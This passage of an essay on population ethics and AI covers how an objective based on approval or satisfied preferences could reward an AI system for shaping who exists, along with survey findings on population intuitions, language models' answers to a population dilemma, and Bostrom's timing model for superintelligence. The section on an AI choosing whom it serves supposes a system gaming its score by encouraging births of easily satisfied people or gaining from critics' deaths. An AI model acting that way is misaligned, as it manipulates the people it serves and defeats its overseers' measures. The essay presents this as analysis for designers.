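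A defender of fixed dates could reply that the purpose is to prevent new manipulation, not to certify that the existing population came about fairly. This defence is reasonable because a rule can remove the reward for future killings even if it does nothing to compensate for past ones. But it works only under three conditions. The date must already have passed when people learn of it, or they will compete to increase their numbers before it arrives. People who die after the date must keep their votes, or killing them will still benefit their opponents. And the designers must not be able to compare several dates and pick the one whose population agrees with them.

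Even then, the rule excludes many people. By the end of 2026, a cutoff date of 1 January 2000 would exclude everyone under 27. In the three-policy example, fixing the group today would leave only the 100 existing people, who would choose Deplete. The rule prevents anyone from gaining votes through births, but it does so by ignoring everyone born after the date. Giving a trustee a veto would partly offset this exclusion without restoring the incentive to have more children, because the trustee's power would not grow with the number of births.

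Another suggestion is for the system to first ask existing people to define, on reflection, which people should count, whether alive or not. In a second stage, it would consult everyone who fits the definition, so headcounts would be irrelevant at that stage. But if Dr. Evil had made his copies before the first stage, the copies would write the definition.

### An AI that can choose whom it serves

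An AI system could have the same incentive as Dr. Evil. Suppose its goal is to maximize the share of living people who approve of its decisions, and 60 of the 100 existing people approve. It could try to persuade the other 40. It could also encourage the birth of 100 people who would approve of almost anything, which would raise its approval from 60% to 80%. If the 40 critics died and nobody replaced them, its approval would reach 100%.

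A goal of satisfying preferences creates a similar incentive to bring about people like Ada, whose few wants are easy to satisfy. Even without any intent to cheat, a system that searched widely enough for the highest-scoring policy would find that creating contented people was often easier than satisfying demanding ones. This is an inference from how the goal is defined, not an observation of an AI system's behavior. According to Baum, earlier writing on AI and social choice gave little attention to changes in who holds values and which values they hold. The exceptions he mentions are brief discussions by Russell, on "preference engineering", and by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, on poor people who have learned to want less.

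The incentive arises only if the system can foresee and influence who will exist, and if those people will affect its score. A chatbot trained on annotators' past comparisons of answers has no such incentive, because new births don't affect its score. A system might meet both conditions if it advised governments on housing or family policy over several decades and we judged it by how satisfied the population was.

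The system's incentive to create Adas also depends on whose preferences it counts. If it counts only the people alive at the start, it gains nothing by creating Adas, though it could still gain by persuading existing people to want less. If it counts whoever will exist as a result of its choice, it has a strong incentive to create Adas. Counting all possible people does not remove that incentive, because a future full of Adas could still contain the most satisfied preferences.

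If a designer told the system to ignore the preferences of anyone whose existence it had caused, the rule would exclude nearly everyone after a few generations, because almost any large policy changes when people meet and conceive. A narrower rule could exclude only people whom the system created in order to raise its score. We can sometimes apply such a rule to humans by considering their motives, but it would be harder to apply to a system that ranks every policy by score, because everything the system does is meant to raise that score.

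Baum suggests that the system could mainly try to maximise total experienced welfare, and follow society's values wherever doing so would not reduce that total by much. This would limit the damage from a manipulated vote, because winning the vote would not be enough to justify a policy that made people miserable. But he acknowledges that someone could also manipulate a welfare goal, for instance by altering how much sentient beings can feel. Combining the goals would also bring back the total view, and with it the repugnant conclusion. In the three-policy example, the system would recommend Expand unless its designers were willing to give up 5,500 of the 16,000 points to let the community have Conserve.

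## What people judge about creating lives, and what an AI would learn from them

Designers who can't settle on a theory of population ethics might instead train a system on people's judgements about particular cases. Psychologists have only recently begun to study those judgements. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine online studies with 5,776 participants in the United States. Most of the studies used a happiness scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss), with 0 as neither good nor bad.

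### Adding one person

Narveson's slogan is that we are neutral about making happy people. To test this, Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people to imagine a world of one million people, all at happiness level 0, and to judge how adding one person at +100 would change it. The scale ran from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. The average was 5.06. For a person at −100, it was 3.08, so participants thought the miserable life made the world worse by about as much as the happy one made it better. Even adding a person at 0 scored 4.23.

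Another 369 people considered adding one person to either an empty world or a world of ten billion people with happiness at 0. Their average rating for adding a happy person was 5.64 in the empty world and 4.74 in the populated one. For adding a miserable person, the averages were 2.38 and 3.14, respectively. Fewer than 2% of participants said the question made no sense to them or that they didn't know.

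These results count against the claim that most people share the intuition of neutrality. But a newcomer at +100 is far happier than everyone else, so adding them also counts as an improvement under the average view. And people may think that a happy child makes the world better without thinking that anyone has a reason to have one. Caviola and colleagues also describe a survey by the economist Dean Spears that asked about a couple's decision. Nearly 75% of participants thought that a child's future happiness and suffering were both relevant, while 15% thought that only suffering was.

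Stijn Bruers, one of two experts who evaluated the research for a project called The Unjournal, had only weak confidence in the finding. According to David Reinstein, who summarised the evaluations, Bruers expects people's answers to depend on which other populations they can choose from. People might return to the procreation asymmetry if it helped them avoid the repugnant conclusion.

### How much happiness makes up for suffering

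In another study, 474 people imagined one of two worlds. In the first, some people always feel as if they are falling in love and the rest always feel as if they are being tortured. In the second, everyone's life mixes the two feelings. Participants said what share of happiness the world would need to be better than no world at all. The average answer was about 75% for both worlds, which in the first means three happy people for each unhappy one.

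Because torture may be more intense than falling in love, a later study told 278 people that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally strong. The average answer fell to 62% happy people, but the most common answer was 51%. The second evaluator, who was anonymous, objected to reporting such averages as what "people believe", since an average may not match anyone's view. An AI system trained to match the average could likewise reflect a view that nobody holds.

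When the researchers varied the intensity of the feelings for 356 other participants, the answers changed surprisingly little. People wanted 82% of the population to be happy when the happiness was mild and the suffering extreme, and 62% when the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild. If "mild" means 1 on the scale and "extreme" means 100, the total view requires more than 99% in the first case and only about 1% in the second. These answers are hard to interpret as a rate at which people trade happiness for suffering.

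Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, thinks the researchers overlooked one explanation for their seemingly contradictory results. They asked participants when a world becomes positive, but not when it becomes negative. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally might want 60% happy people before calling a world positive, and 60% unhappy people before calling it negative. Asking both questions would test this explanation.

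Asking people about an action seems to affect their answers even more. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* describes preliminary work by the same team, in which people wanted roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would push a button to create a world. A system trained on answers to the button question would be very reluctant to create anyone, while one trained on answers about adding a single happy person would learn to approve of doing so.

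### Averages, totals and second thoughts

On the average view, a small population and a large one are equally good if everyone in both is equally happy. Caviola and colleagues found that participants did have a preference. In one study, 402 people compared happy populations on a scale where 7 is a strong preference for the larger one. On average, they preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 (5.12), but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion (3.71). Another 387 people compared unhappy populations and on average preferred the smaller one in every comparison, most strongly when the numbers were in the billions (2.32).

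People also care about average happiness. When 427 participants compared 4,000 people at a happiness level of 60 with 6,000 at 40, most favoured the smaller, happier group, although both groups had a total happiness of 240,000. In the whole study, which also covered unhappy populations, only 47% of participants recognised that the totals were equal, but those who did showed the same pattern.

The researchers then tested whether people prefer the population with the better total or the better average. They asked 461 people to compare 1,000 people at +100 with larger but less happy populations, or 1,000 people at −100 with larger but less unhappy ones. They told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think long and hard. In the table, scores above 4 indicate a preference for the population with the better total, and scores below 4 for the one with the better average.

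| Larger population | Happy, quick | Happy, reflective | Unhappy, quick | Unhappy, reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at ±90 | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.34 | 4.76 |
| 100,000 at ±70 | 3.51 | 4.21 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
| 100,000 at ±50 | 2.71 | 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.19 |
| 1 million at ±50 | 2.87 | 3.49 | 3.44 | 3.77 |
| 1 billion at ±50 | 2.91 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 4.22 |

Reflection moved every score towards the total view, though usually by less than a point. This is weak evidence about what people would want after the much longer hypothetical reflection in CEV. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may start from averages because they are shown those figures, whereas they have to multiply to get totals. If so, reflection might have the opposite effect when totals are easier to see.

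Caviola and colleagues asked 245 people to compare 1,000 people at −100 with a population of those same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at −90. On average, participants preferred the second population, even though twice as many people in it live in agony, and those who reflected still did. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten gave the same answer about adding people to hell, and the blogger replied that he had never met anyone with such intuitions. Yet when the study's participants were asked a general question, they said it would be bad to add unhappy people, even ones less unhappy than the average.

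A system trained on comparisons of whole populations would therefore probably favour Conserve over Expand, because Expand's average is much lower. If it were instead trained on questions about adding one resident at a time, it would probably learn to treat each additional happy resident as an improvement, which is the main argument for Expand.

### Where people put zero

Participants in these studies had to accept the researchers' neutral level, and many misunderstood it. In the study behind the table, 159 of 622 recruits failed a question about how someone at 0 would feel, and 96 of those thought the person would be extremely unhappy. Caviola and colleagues left everyone who failed the question out of the results.

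Ordinary wellbeing surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10 and don't mark a neutral level. People's choices don't reveal one either, so researchers have asked people directly where it lies. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight estimates, mostly from small samples, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. Much of the variation comes from differences in the questions. In one British pilot survey, people put the point at which life is no longer worth living at 1.26, and the point of balance between satisfied and dissatisfied at 5.30.

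Dupret and Plant give the example of saving someone who will live another 30 years and rate their life at 7. If the neutral level is 5, each year is worth 2 points and the benefit is 60. If the neutral level is 2, the benefit is 150. High and low neutral levels both cause problems. A neutral level of 5 implies that it is bad to extend the lives of the many people who rate theirs below 5, while a neutral level of 0 implies that no life could be bad, even one of constant agony.

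Much smaller shifts can reverse a ranking of populations. On the total view, 1,000 people at 7 and 3,000 people at 4 are equally good if the neutral level is 2.5. The largest survey that Dupret and Plant list, of 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK, gave estimates on both sides of that level. Questions about saving people from dying gave 2.39, which makes the larger population better by 4,830 to 4,610. Questions about saving people from non-existence gave 2.54, which makes the smaller one better by 4,460 to 4,380. The same shift matters more when the populations differ more in size. If one has ten billion more people than the other, moving the neutral level by a tenth of a point changes the gap between their totals by a billion points.

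The neutral level also affects how bad the repugnant conclusion looks. In studies cited by the philosopher William MacAskill and summarised on Astral Codex Ten, 16% of Americans said their lives contained more suffering than happiness, and 9% wished they had never been born. The blogger estimated from such figures that about a tenth of people live below the neutral level, so a life barely worth living might resemble that of an American on $15,000 a year. Ryberg (2004), in *The repugnant conclusion and worthwhile living*, argues that even privileged lives are often close to neutral, and that selective memory and our drive to survive lead us to overrate them. On either account, the huge population in the repugnant conclusion would live better than most people imagine. But Ryberg's claim is hard to reconcile with the surveys, since most people in rich countries rate their lives well above the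 lower estimates of the neutral level.

### Three answers that don't fit together

Suppose a developer asks annotators to compare these populations two at a time:

- Small: 4,000 people at 60.
- Mixed: the same 4,000 people at 60, and another 2,000 at 5.
- Equal: 6,000 people at 42.

The first two comparisons follow the mere addition paradox. Mixed seems better than Small, and Caviola and colleagues' participants agreed in general terms that it is good to add happy people, even ones less happy than the average. Equal seems better than Mixed because it is more equal and has a higher total (252,000 against 250,000). But Small seems better than Equal, since participants clearly preferred 4,000 people at 60 to 6,000 at 40, and people in Equal are at 42, which is hardly different. So each population seems worse than one of the others.

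Some people resist judging Equal better than Mixed because choosing Equal looks like taking welfare from people who already have it. The Astral Codex Ten blogger replies that we are choosing which world to create, so nobody loses anything. If we had thought of Equal first, few of us would want to replace it with a less equal world that was worse on average.

A standard reward model can't represent all three answers, because it gives each option a single score. If 70% of annotators give each answer and they see each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal. The model then predicts an even split on every question, even though most annotators agreed on each one.

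If the developer leaves out one question, the answers give a definite ranking, but the ranking depends on which question is missing. Equal comes first if the developer never asks people to compare Small and Equal, Small comes first if the missing comparison is Small and Mixed, and Mixed comes first if it is Mixed and Equal. A developer could therefore determine which option wins without noticing.

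Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every voter is consistent, but here some individuals also contradict themselves. In the study about adding less happy people, 27% of participants favoured total happiness when they answered the general question but average happiness when they compared specific populations.

### What language models answer

Language models don't simply reproduce the public's moral views. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) tested 15 of them on utilitarian dilemmas. Unlike ordinary people, the models tended to reject harming some people to help others, while strongly endorsing equal concern for everyone. The dilemmas weren't about population size, so the results don't show whether a model would favour total or average wellbeing.

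Opper's *Should we choose World Z over World A?* puts a population case to six models. World A has 10 billion people with an extremely high quality of life, and World Z has 100 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living. After a discussion, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.6 voted to create World Z, and Perplexity Sonar Pro voted against it.

This was a single run. The prompt asked which world to create "to maximize the total sum of happiness", so it tested whether the models would apply the total view, not whether they accept it. Kimi wrote that "No" would have been correct if the question had been about flourishing or about the most intuitively appealing world. The models also overlooked a gap in the prompt. World Z has 10,000 times as many people as World A, so its total is higher only if each life there contains more than a ten-thousandth of the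 welfare of a life in World A. Gemini wrote that any positive amount would be enough, which is false.

### Whether to trust judgements about billions

People may reject the repugnant conclusion only because they can't picture billions of lives. As Jacobsson (2019) explains in *The Repugnant Conclusion and intuitions about large number cases*, Broome compares the problem to building a bridge over a broad river, where we should rely on theory instead of everyday intuition. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues that the opposition rests only on an intuition that several factors could distort.

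Caviola and colleagues' results suggest that these judgments can't be explained just by people's trouble with large numbers. Raising the number of people at happiness level 50 from 100,000 to a billion moved the quick answers only from 2.71 to 2.91. The same change in the number of unhappy people moved them from 3.12 to 3.80, and the reflective answers from 3.19 to 4.22. If people simply couldn't take in a billion, both changes should have had similarly small effects. People may believe that extra misery always makes things worse, while extra people at level 50 can't make up for a lower quality of life. A dislike of crowded worlds could also explain the difference, since it would count against a billion people whether they were happy or not. The instructions ruled out overpopulation, but comments from participants in a similar study suggest that some worried about crowding anyway.

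Several philosophers reject the sceptical argument. Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, considers the evidence that people are insensitive to numbers and finds the case unconvincing. Pummer, in *Intuitions about large number cases*, discusses the related judgement that no number of very mild hangnail pains, each felt by a different person, would be worse than two years of torture for one person. He argues that this judgement has decent support that doesn't depend on imagining very large numbers. Jacobsson suggests that Broome would struggle with versions of the repugnant conclusion that involve fewer people. Sakamoto's comparison of 10 people with 101 is one such version.

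It is also unclear what could replace these judgements. We can't observe that one population is better than another, so we can test a theory of population ethics against little except consistency and what seems right on reflection. Huemer's own case for the repugnant conclusion relies on ethical intuitions about other comparisons. The Astral Codex Ten blogger is more certain that the conclusion is bad than that every step towards it is sound, so he rejects some step without knowing which, while someone more certain of the steps would accept the conclusion.

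Distrust of large numbers doesn't clearly favour either theory, because some of the steps depend on large numbers too. Inequality Aversion, for example, requires that enough tiny gains can make up for a large loss, however many people that takes. A designer who distrusts annotators' answers about billions of people should therefore give those answers less weight, whichever theory they support, and rely more on cases small enough for annotators to picture.

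## How the timing of advanced AI depends on whether future people count

Developers and governments already have to decide when to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task, and these theories lead to sharply different answers. An early launch might save many existing people from dying of disease and old age. It might also kill everyone, and then nobody else would be born. A view that counts only existing people treats that outcome as some eight billion early deaths, while the total view also counts the loss of every good life that would have followed.

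### The case for launching early

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates which launch date for superintelligence would be best for people alive today, explicitly setting future generations aside. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a capable enough AI might find cures for most of what kills them.

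His simplest model needs only two numbers. The average person can expect about 40 more years of life, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, they could expect roughly 1 / 0.0007, or 1,400 years. Suppose that launching now would kill everyone with probability x and would otherwise bring these longer lives. Launching raises life expectancy if

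(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The exact length of the longer life makes little difference, since 400 years would still give a threshold of 90%. But a great deal depends on medicine conquering ageing. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be about 33%.

The general formula also allows for changes in how good life is. Let m<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch, and let q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> be the quality of a year of life before and after. A constant death rate m gives a life expectancy of 1/m, so launching is better for existing people if

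x < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub> × m<sub>1</sub>) / (q<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>0</sub>).

If people could expect to live only 60 years after a launch, making each of those years twice as good would raise the threshold from 33% to 67%.

### How long to wait

A 97% threshold tells us only that launching now beats never launching. Waiting a few years might be better than either, because researchers could use the time to make the system safer. Bostrom supposes that the risk starts at p<sub>0</sub> and falls by a fixed fraction g each year. The launch date that gives existing people the most expected years of life is then

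t* = (1/r) × ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r) / (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)], where r = −ln(1 − g).

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately.

With an initial risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years, when the remaining risk is 18.6%. Waiting another year would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points. But each person would have a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, and the launch would have succeeded about four times in five, so waiting would also give each person about a 2% chance of missing a successful launch, which cancels out the benefit.

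Discounting future years, so that they count for less the further off they are, makes a long life less valuable and usually favours waiting. It has the opposite effect if life after a launch would be much better, because an impatient person wants the improvement soon. Bostrom's formulas give these delays for the same example:

| Quality of life after launch | No discounting | 3% discount a year |
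|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

Even if the life to be gained were infinitely good and discounted at 3%, it would be worth delaying the launch by about 3.6 years to improve the odds of getting it.

People may also value their first extra decade more than their hundredth. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* allows for this with three degrees of risk aversion. If life becomes twice as good, the highest degree lengthens the discounted delay from 6.7 to 9.0 years.

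Existing people's interests conflict in ways these averages don't show. Under the undiscounted formula, the best delay is about four months for someone expected to live another 10 years and nearly 13 years for someone expected to live another 60. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the badly off have more reason to hurry, and argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would usually make the best date earlier.

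He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they can study. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He does not offer this as a policy recommendation, partly because a badly run pause could push development into secret or military projects.

### The same decision with future people included

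Bostrom had reached a very different result in 2003, when he took an impersonal perspective that included everyone who might ever live. He later summarised that work as showing that even very long delays can in theory be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. For example, suppose humanity could have a billion good years after a successful launch, and each year of delay uses up one of them. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% would then be worth a delay of up to 12 million years, if nothing else could go wrong in the meantime.

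Waiting to launch advanced AI also exposes humanity to other dangers. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to launch is when waiting another year would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as other dangers would lower the chance of surviving until launch. The years before launch barely matter in this model because the future after it is so large. To compare this with the calculation for existing people, suppose that the initial risk from AI is 50% and that humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of dying out from some other cause.

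| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best delay, existing people only | Risk at launch | Best delay, future people included | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 170 years | 9% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 18.6% | 38 years | 0.9% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 8.4 years | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 3.1 years | 0.04% |

The two calculations differ most when safety research is slow. When it is fast, they differ by only a year or two, and people with different views on population ethics could agree on a short pause.

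The difference depends more on who can still benefit after a delay than on the enormous number of future people, because the size of the total benefit has little effect on the delay. If a successful launch gave existing people a million years each instead of 1,400, their best delay in the second row would fall only from 9.4 years to 9.1. Existing people die at a rate of 2.5% a year, and anyone who dies before the launch misses its benefits. If future people count too, those deaths are still bad, but other people will be alive to enjoy the benefits. Only extinction would prevent that, and we have assumed that the yearly risk of extinction from other causes is 25 times lower than the death rate.

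### Whether extinction is worse than everyone dying

The long delays in the table assume that it would be good for humanity to continue. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes two things that could be bad about extinction: the process of dying out and the later state in which no humans exist. Only the process matters on what Torres calls equivalence views, while on further-loss views the absence of later people is also bad.

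Parfit illustrated a further-loss view by comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the first war, because only the second war prevents everything that could have come later. On an equivalence view, the last 1% of deaths are as bad as any other 1%.

If an AI persuaded everyone, by honest argument, not to have children, Narveson would see nothing wrong with the resulting extinction as long as it harmed nobody. But Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime.

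Bostrom's 2026 model treats extinction as an equivalence view does, since it counts only the years that existing people would lose. But someone can hold an equivalence view and still reject his gamble. Torres holds such a view, with some qualifications, and still thinks we should try hard to prevent a catastrophe that causes human extinction. Such a catastrophe would kill more than eight billion people. Those who saw it coming might also suffer in ways that people in other disasters do not, because they would know that nobody would survive them, and Bostrom's model leaves out this suffering.

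Further-loss views also disagree about how much a future is worth, and some of the theories that count future people can value it negatively:

- On the total view, survival is good if later lives contain more good than bad in total.
- On a critical-level rule with a level of 30, a future in which everyone lives at 40 is good, but one in which everyone lives at 20 is bad.
- On the average view, a future is good only if later people live better than the average of everyone else who ever exists.
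- On a strict procreation asymmetry, later lives can count against survival but never for it.

Mogensen points out that Parfit leaned towards thinking that history as a whole would prove worthwhile, but said only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Others expect so much suffering, particularly among the animals we use, that they doubt whether survival is desirable. Someone who thought the future would be bad on balance would have little reason to support a long delay, but no reason to want a violent extinction either. Even Benatar, who thinks humanity should die out, accepts this only through people choosing to stop having children.

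One can also oppose the gamble without thinking we have any reason to create happy people. Mogensen notes that some philosophers, including Frick, think humanity itself is worth conserving, as we might conserve a language or an old forest. On this view, we have a reason to avoid extinction that doesn't grow with the number of people who could live later. This view may be closer to what many people feel about extinction than the total view is, but it is much harder to put into a formula.

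The definition of humanity also matters. Torres notes that Bostrom once defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include an AI that had killed us all. On the total view, the survival of such an AI would make up for some of the loss only if the AI had welfare of its own.

### Would people accept the gamble?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström is alarmed by Bostrom's paper and makes three main objections. The first is that the paper leaves out future generations, which Bostrom's earlier work had emphasised. Häggström thinks stating this limitation openly is not enough. If policymakers take the paper as a reason to hurry, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one view implies, but he still chose to publish that analysis and postpone the one that includes future generations.

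Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance, all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view, so it was worth finding out what it implied. This is a fair defence of the calculation but a weaker one of the surgery comparison. Readers could easily take that comparison as a description of our actual situation, even though a patient's death in surgery, unlike human extinction, does not prevent future generations from being born.

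Häggström's second objection is that the model assumes people care only about their own well-being. He expects that an average person would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. To see how much someone would have to care about humanity's survival to refuse, suppose they value it as much as F years of their own life, and that humanity will survive if nobody launches. Launching is then better for them if x is below 1,360 / (1,400 + F).

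A person who valued humanity's survival as much as their own remaining 40 years of life would still accept a risk of up to 94%. If they valued it as much as 1,400 years of life, they would accept up to about 49%. To refuse a 1% risk, they would have to value it at about 135,000 years. Most people who would refuse probably don't value humanity's survival that highly. More likely, they don't think 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40. If so, the calculation goes wrong mainly by overvaluing very long lives, and only partly by leaving out future people.

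Bostrom considers the view that a life is complete after about seventy years. He rejects it because people may lose interest in living longer mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also considers concern for family members. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers, so he thinks the two preferences roughly cancel out. Häggström notes that this argument covers only relatives who are already alive. When a commenter raised people's wish for the world not to end, Bostrom said it belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he had put off.

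The commenters disagreed about how strong that wish is. One thought people care a great deal about the future of humanity, even if not very coherently. Another replied that falling birth rates, personal saving and climate policy all suggest otherwise, and cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked a plain question. Birth rates seem poor evidence, because someone can want humanity to continue without wanting another child. The study is better evidence, but it does not show that people would risk extinction to live longer.

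Häggström's third concern is consent. He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a related objection by saying that we can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds and leave the decision to the patient. A world vote would meet Häggström's demand but would still give a say only to people who already exist.

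Another commenter applied the model to earlier generations. If people in 1800 had been offered the same gamble with a 4% chance of success, they could have expected 56 years each instead of 40, so under the model they should have accepted. Had they accepted, very probably none of us would have been born. Someone who counts only existing people can reply that we would not have been there to mind. Many people will find that reply hard to accept, since it applies equally to everyone who might live after us.

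### A 97% risk and the death of 97% of people

In a footnote, Bostrom says that we could define the probability of doom more generally as the expected fraction of the population that dies. A launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone then has the same probability of doom as one that is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random. If survivors live for 1,400 years, each person's life expectancy is 42 years in both cases, so in the simple model either launch is slightly better than never launching.

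Hardly anyone would approve of the second launch, which would kill nearly eight billion people for the benefit of about 240 million. The first seems even worse if we care at all about later generations, because the 240 million survivors of the second could have descendants. So if we condemn the second, we should apparently condemn the first as well. The argument also applies at lower risks. In the example with a 9.4-year delay, the counterpart of the second launch would certainly kill about 1.5 billion people.

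Bostrom has replied that the simple model was meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He adds that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that the lottery would leave some people dead and others with vast lifespans, whereas everyone would share the same fate in the gamble on extinction.

The point about equality separates the two cases, though it would be strange if it made the death of everyone much more acceptable than the death of most people. The distinction between killing and allowing progress helps less, because launching a system that will probably kill everyone is also an act. The comparison suggests that life expectancy is a poor guide to whether a launch would be acceptable, even for someone who gives later generations only a little weight, though it does not refute the claim about life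 expectancy itself.

### Longer lives or new people

A successful launch could reduce the number of births. At a life expectancy of 1,400 years, a world of eight billion people would have about 5.7 million deaths a year, compared with some 62 million now. If the population could not grow, there would be room for less than a tenth as many births as are now needed to replace people who die. Parfit's imagined treatment, which gives everyone a thousand years of life but no children, is an extreme version of the same trade-off. The limit on population might not last, since superintelligence could also make it possible to support far more people.

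Suppose an island can support 100 people at a time for the next 1,400 years. In one future, its first 100 residents live for the whole period. In the other, residents live for 80 years each and children replace them, so 1,750 people live there in all. Each year of life is worth one point of welfare.

| Rule | 100 people for 1,400 years | 1,750 people for 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 140,000 | 140,000 |
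| Average | 1,400 | 80 |
| Critical level, c = 30 | 137,000 | 87,500 |
| First residents only | 140,000 | 8,000 |

The total view ranks the two futures equally. *Life Extension versus Replacement* (2008) explains that theories of this kind make the choice depend entirely on which policy would produce more welfare. That is very hard to estimate, because adding a century or more to people's lives might change the structure of society. Very old people might keep friendships and skills that now die with them, or they might grow bored and hold on to the best jobs for centuries. If their years were even slightly worse on average than those of successive generations, the total view would favour replacing them. The other three rules would favour the long lives unless the difference was large.

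The critical-level figures also depend on what counts as one life. In *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, Thornley argues that any rule with a critical range or a critical level above zero depends on when two stretches of experience belong to the same life, because it makes a deduction for each life. Someone aged 1,300 might remember nothing of their first century and share none of the aims they had then. If we counted each 1,400-year life as 17 shorter ones, the deduction would rise from 3,000 points to 51,000, even though nobody's experiences would change. Thornley takes such problems as a reason to prefer the total view, and adds that anyone who moves towards it should put more effort into ensuring humanity's long-term survival.

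## What an AI system should do while the question is unsettled

A system that advises the community may have to recommend Conserve, Deplete or Expand before anyone has found a satisfactory theory of population ethics. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible for its designers to give up one of the conditions in Arrhenius's impossibility theorems and build in the resulting ranking while people disagree so much about which condition to give up. He argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not rank every pair of outcomes, and he proved how uncertain the theorems require them to be.

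### How many comparisons to leave open

Arrhenius's simplest theorem connects four populations in a circle. Each link rests on a different condition:

- 100 people at 81 and 10,000 at 1 are at least as good as 100 at 80 (Dominance Addition).
- 10,100 people at 2 are at least as good as that mixed population (Inequality Aversion).
- 10,100 people at 3 are better than 10,100 at 2 (Egalitarian Dominance).
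- 100 people at 80 are at least as good as 10,100 at 3 (Quality).

If the system leaves only one of the four links open, the other three still form a chain between its two ends. By transitivity, they settle the comparison in the direction that violates the remaining condition. The system must therefore leave at least two links open to escape the circle without violating a condition outright.

Two can be enough: the critical range from 0 to 40 leaves open only the first and last links.

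### A minimum chance of violating something

The system could instead assign probabilities to different complete rankings. For example, it might assign a 70% probability to one population being better than another and 30% to the reverse. This makes sense if there is a correct ranking and we don't know which it is.

Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four links, so the probabilities that each link is broken must add up to at least 100%. At least one link therefore has a 25% or greater chance of being broken. For a circle with n links, that minimum is 1/n.

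This limits how confident the system can be. If it is 90% sure of each of the first three links, it can be at most 30% sure of Quality. Annotators' answers can easily break the limit. In the earlier example, 70% of annotators preferred Mixed to Small, 70% Equal to Mixed, and 70% Small to Equal. A system can't adopt all three figures as its own probabilities, because the chances of violation would add up to only 90%, and they must add up to at least 100%.

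The limit looks weaker for long chains, but it can stay high when the links rest on only a few principles. The 19 rounds of the mere addition paradox contain 38 comparisons, and judging the original 100 people better than the final 52 million adds a 39th link that completes the cycle. With 39 separate links, the minimum is only 2.6%. However, the 38 comparisons rest on just two principles, one about adding people and one about equalising their welfare. No ranking can satisfy both principles and avoid the repugnant conclusion, so at least one of these three requirements has at least a one-in-three chance of failing.

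### Asking, waiting and choosing at random

To see what such a system would do, suppose it gives these probabilities to four theories:

| Theory | Probability | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 40% | Expand, Conserve, Deplete |
| Average view | 25% | Conserve, Deplete, Expand |
| Critical level of 30 | 15% | Conserve, Expand, Deplete |
| Existing people's welfare only | 20% | Deplete, Conserve, Expand |

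Conserve and Expand each have a 40% chance of being the best policy, and Deplete has a 20% chance. Eckersley suggests that a system could act on the option most likely to be best if that option leads by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Conserve and Expand are tied, so the system would ask for supervision.

If nobody is available to ask, the system could choose at random among the options with enough support. With a minimum of 30%, it would choose between Conserve and Expand with equal probability and never pick Deplete. Eckersley defends this rule on the grounds that the system will sometimes violate a condition but will not systematically sacrifice one objective to another. That is much more reassuring for a system that makes thousands of small decisions than for one that decides a community's future once.

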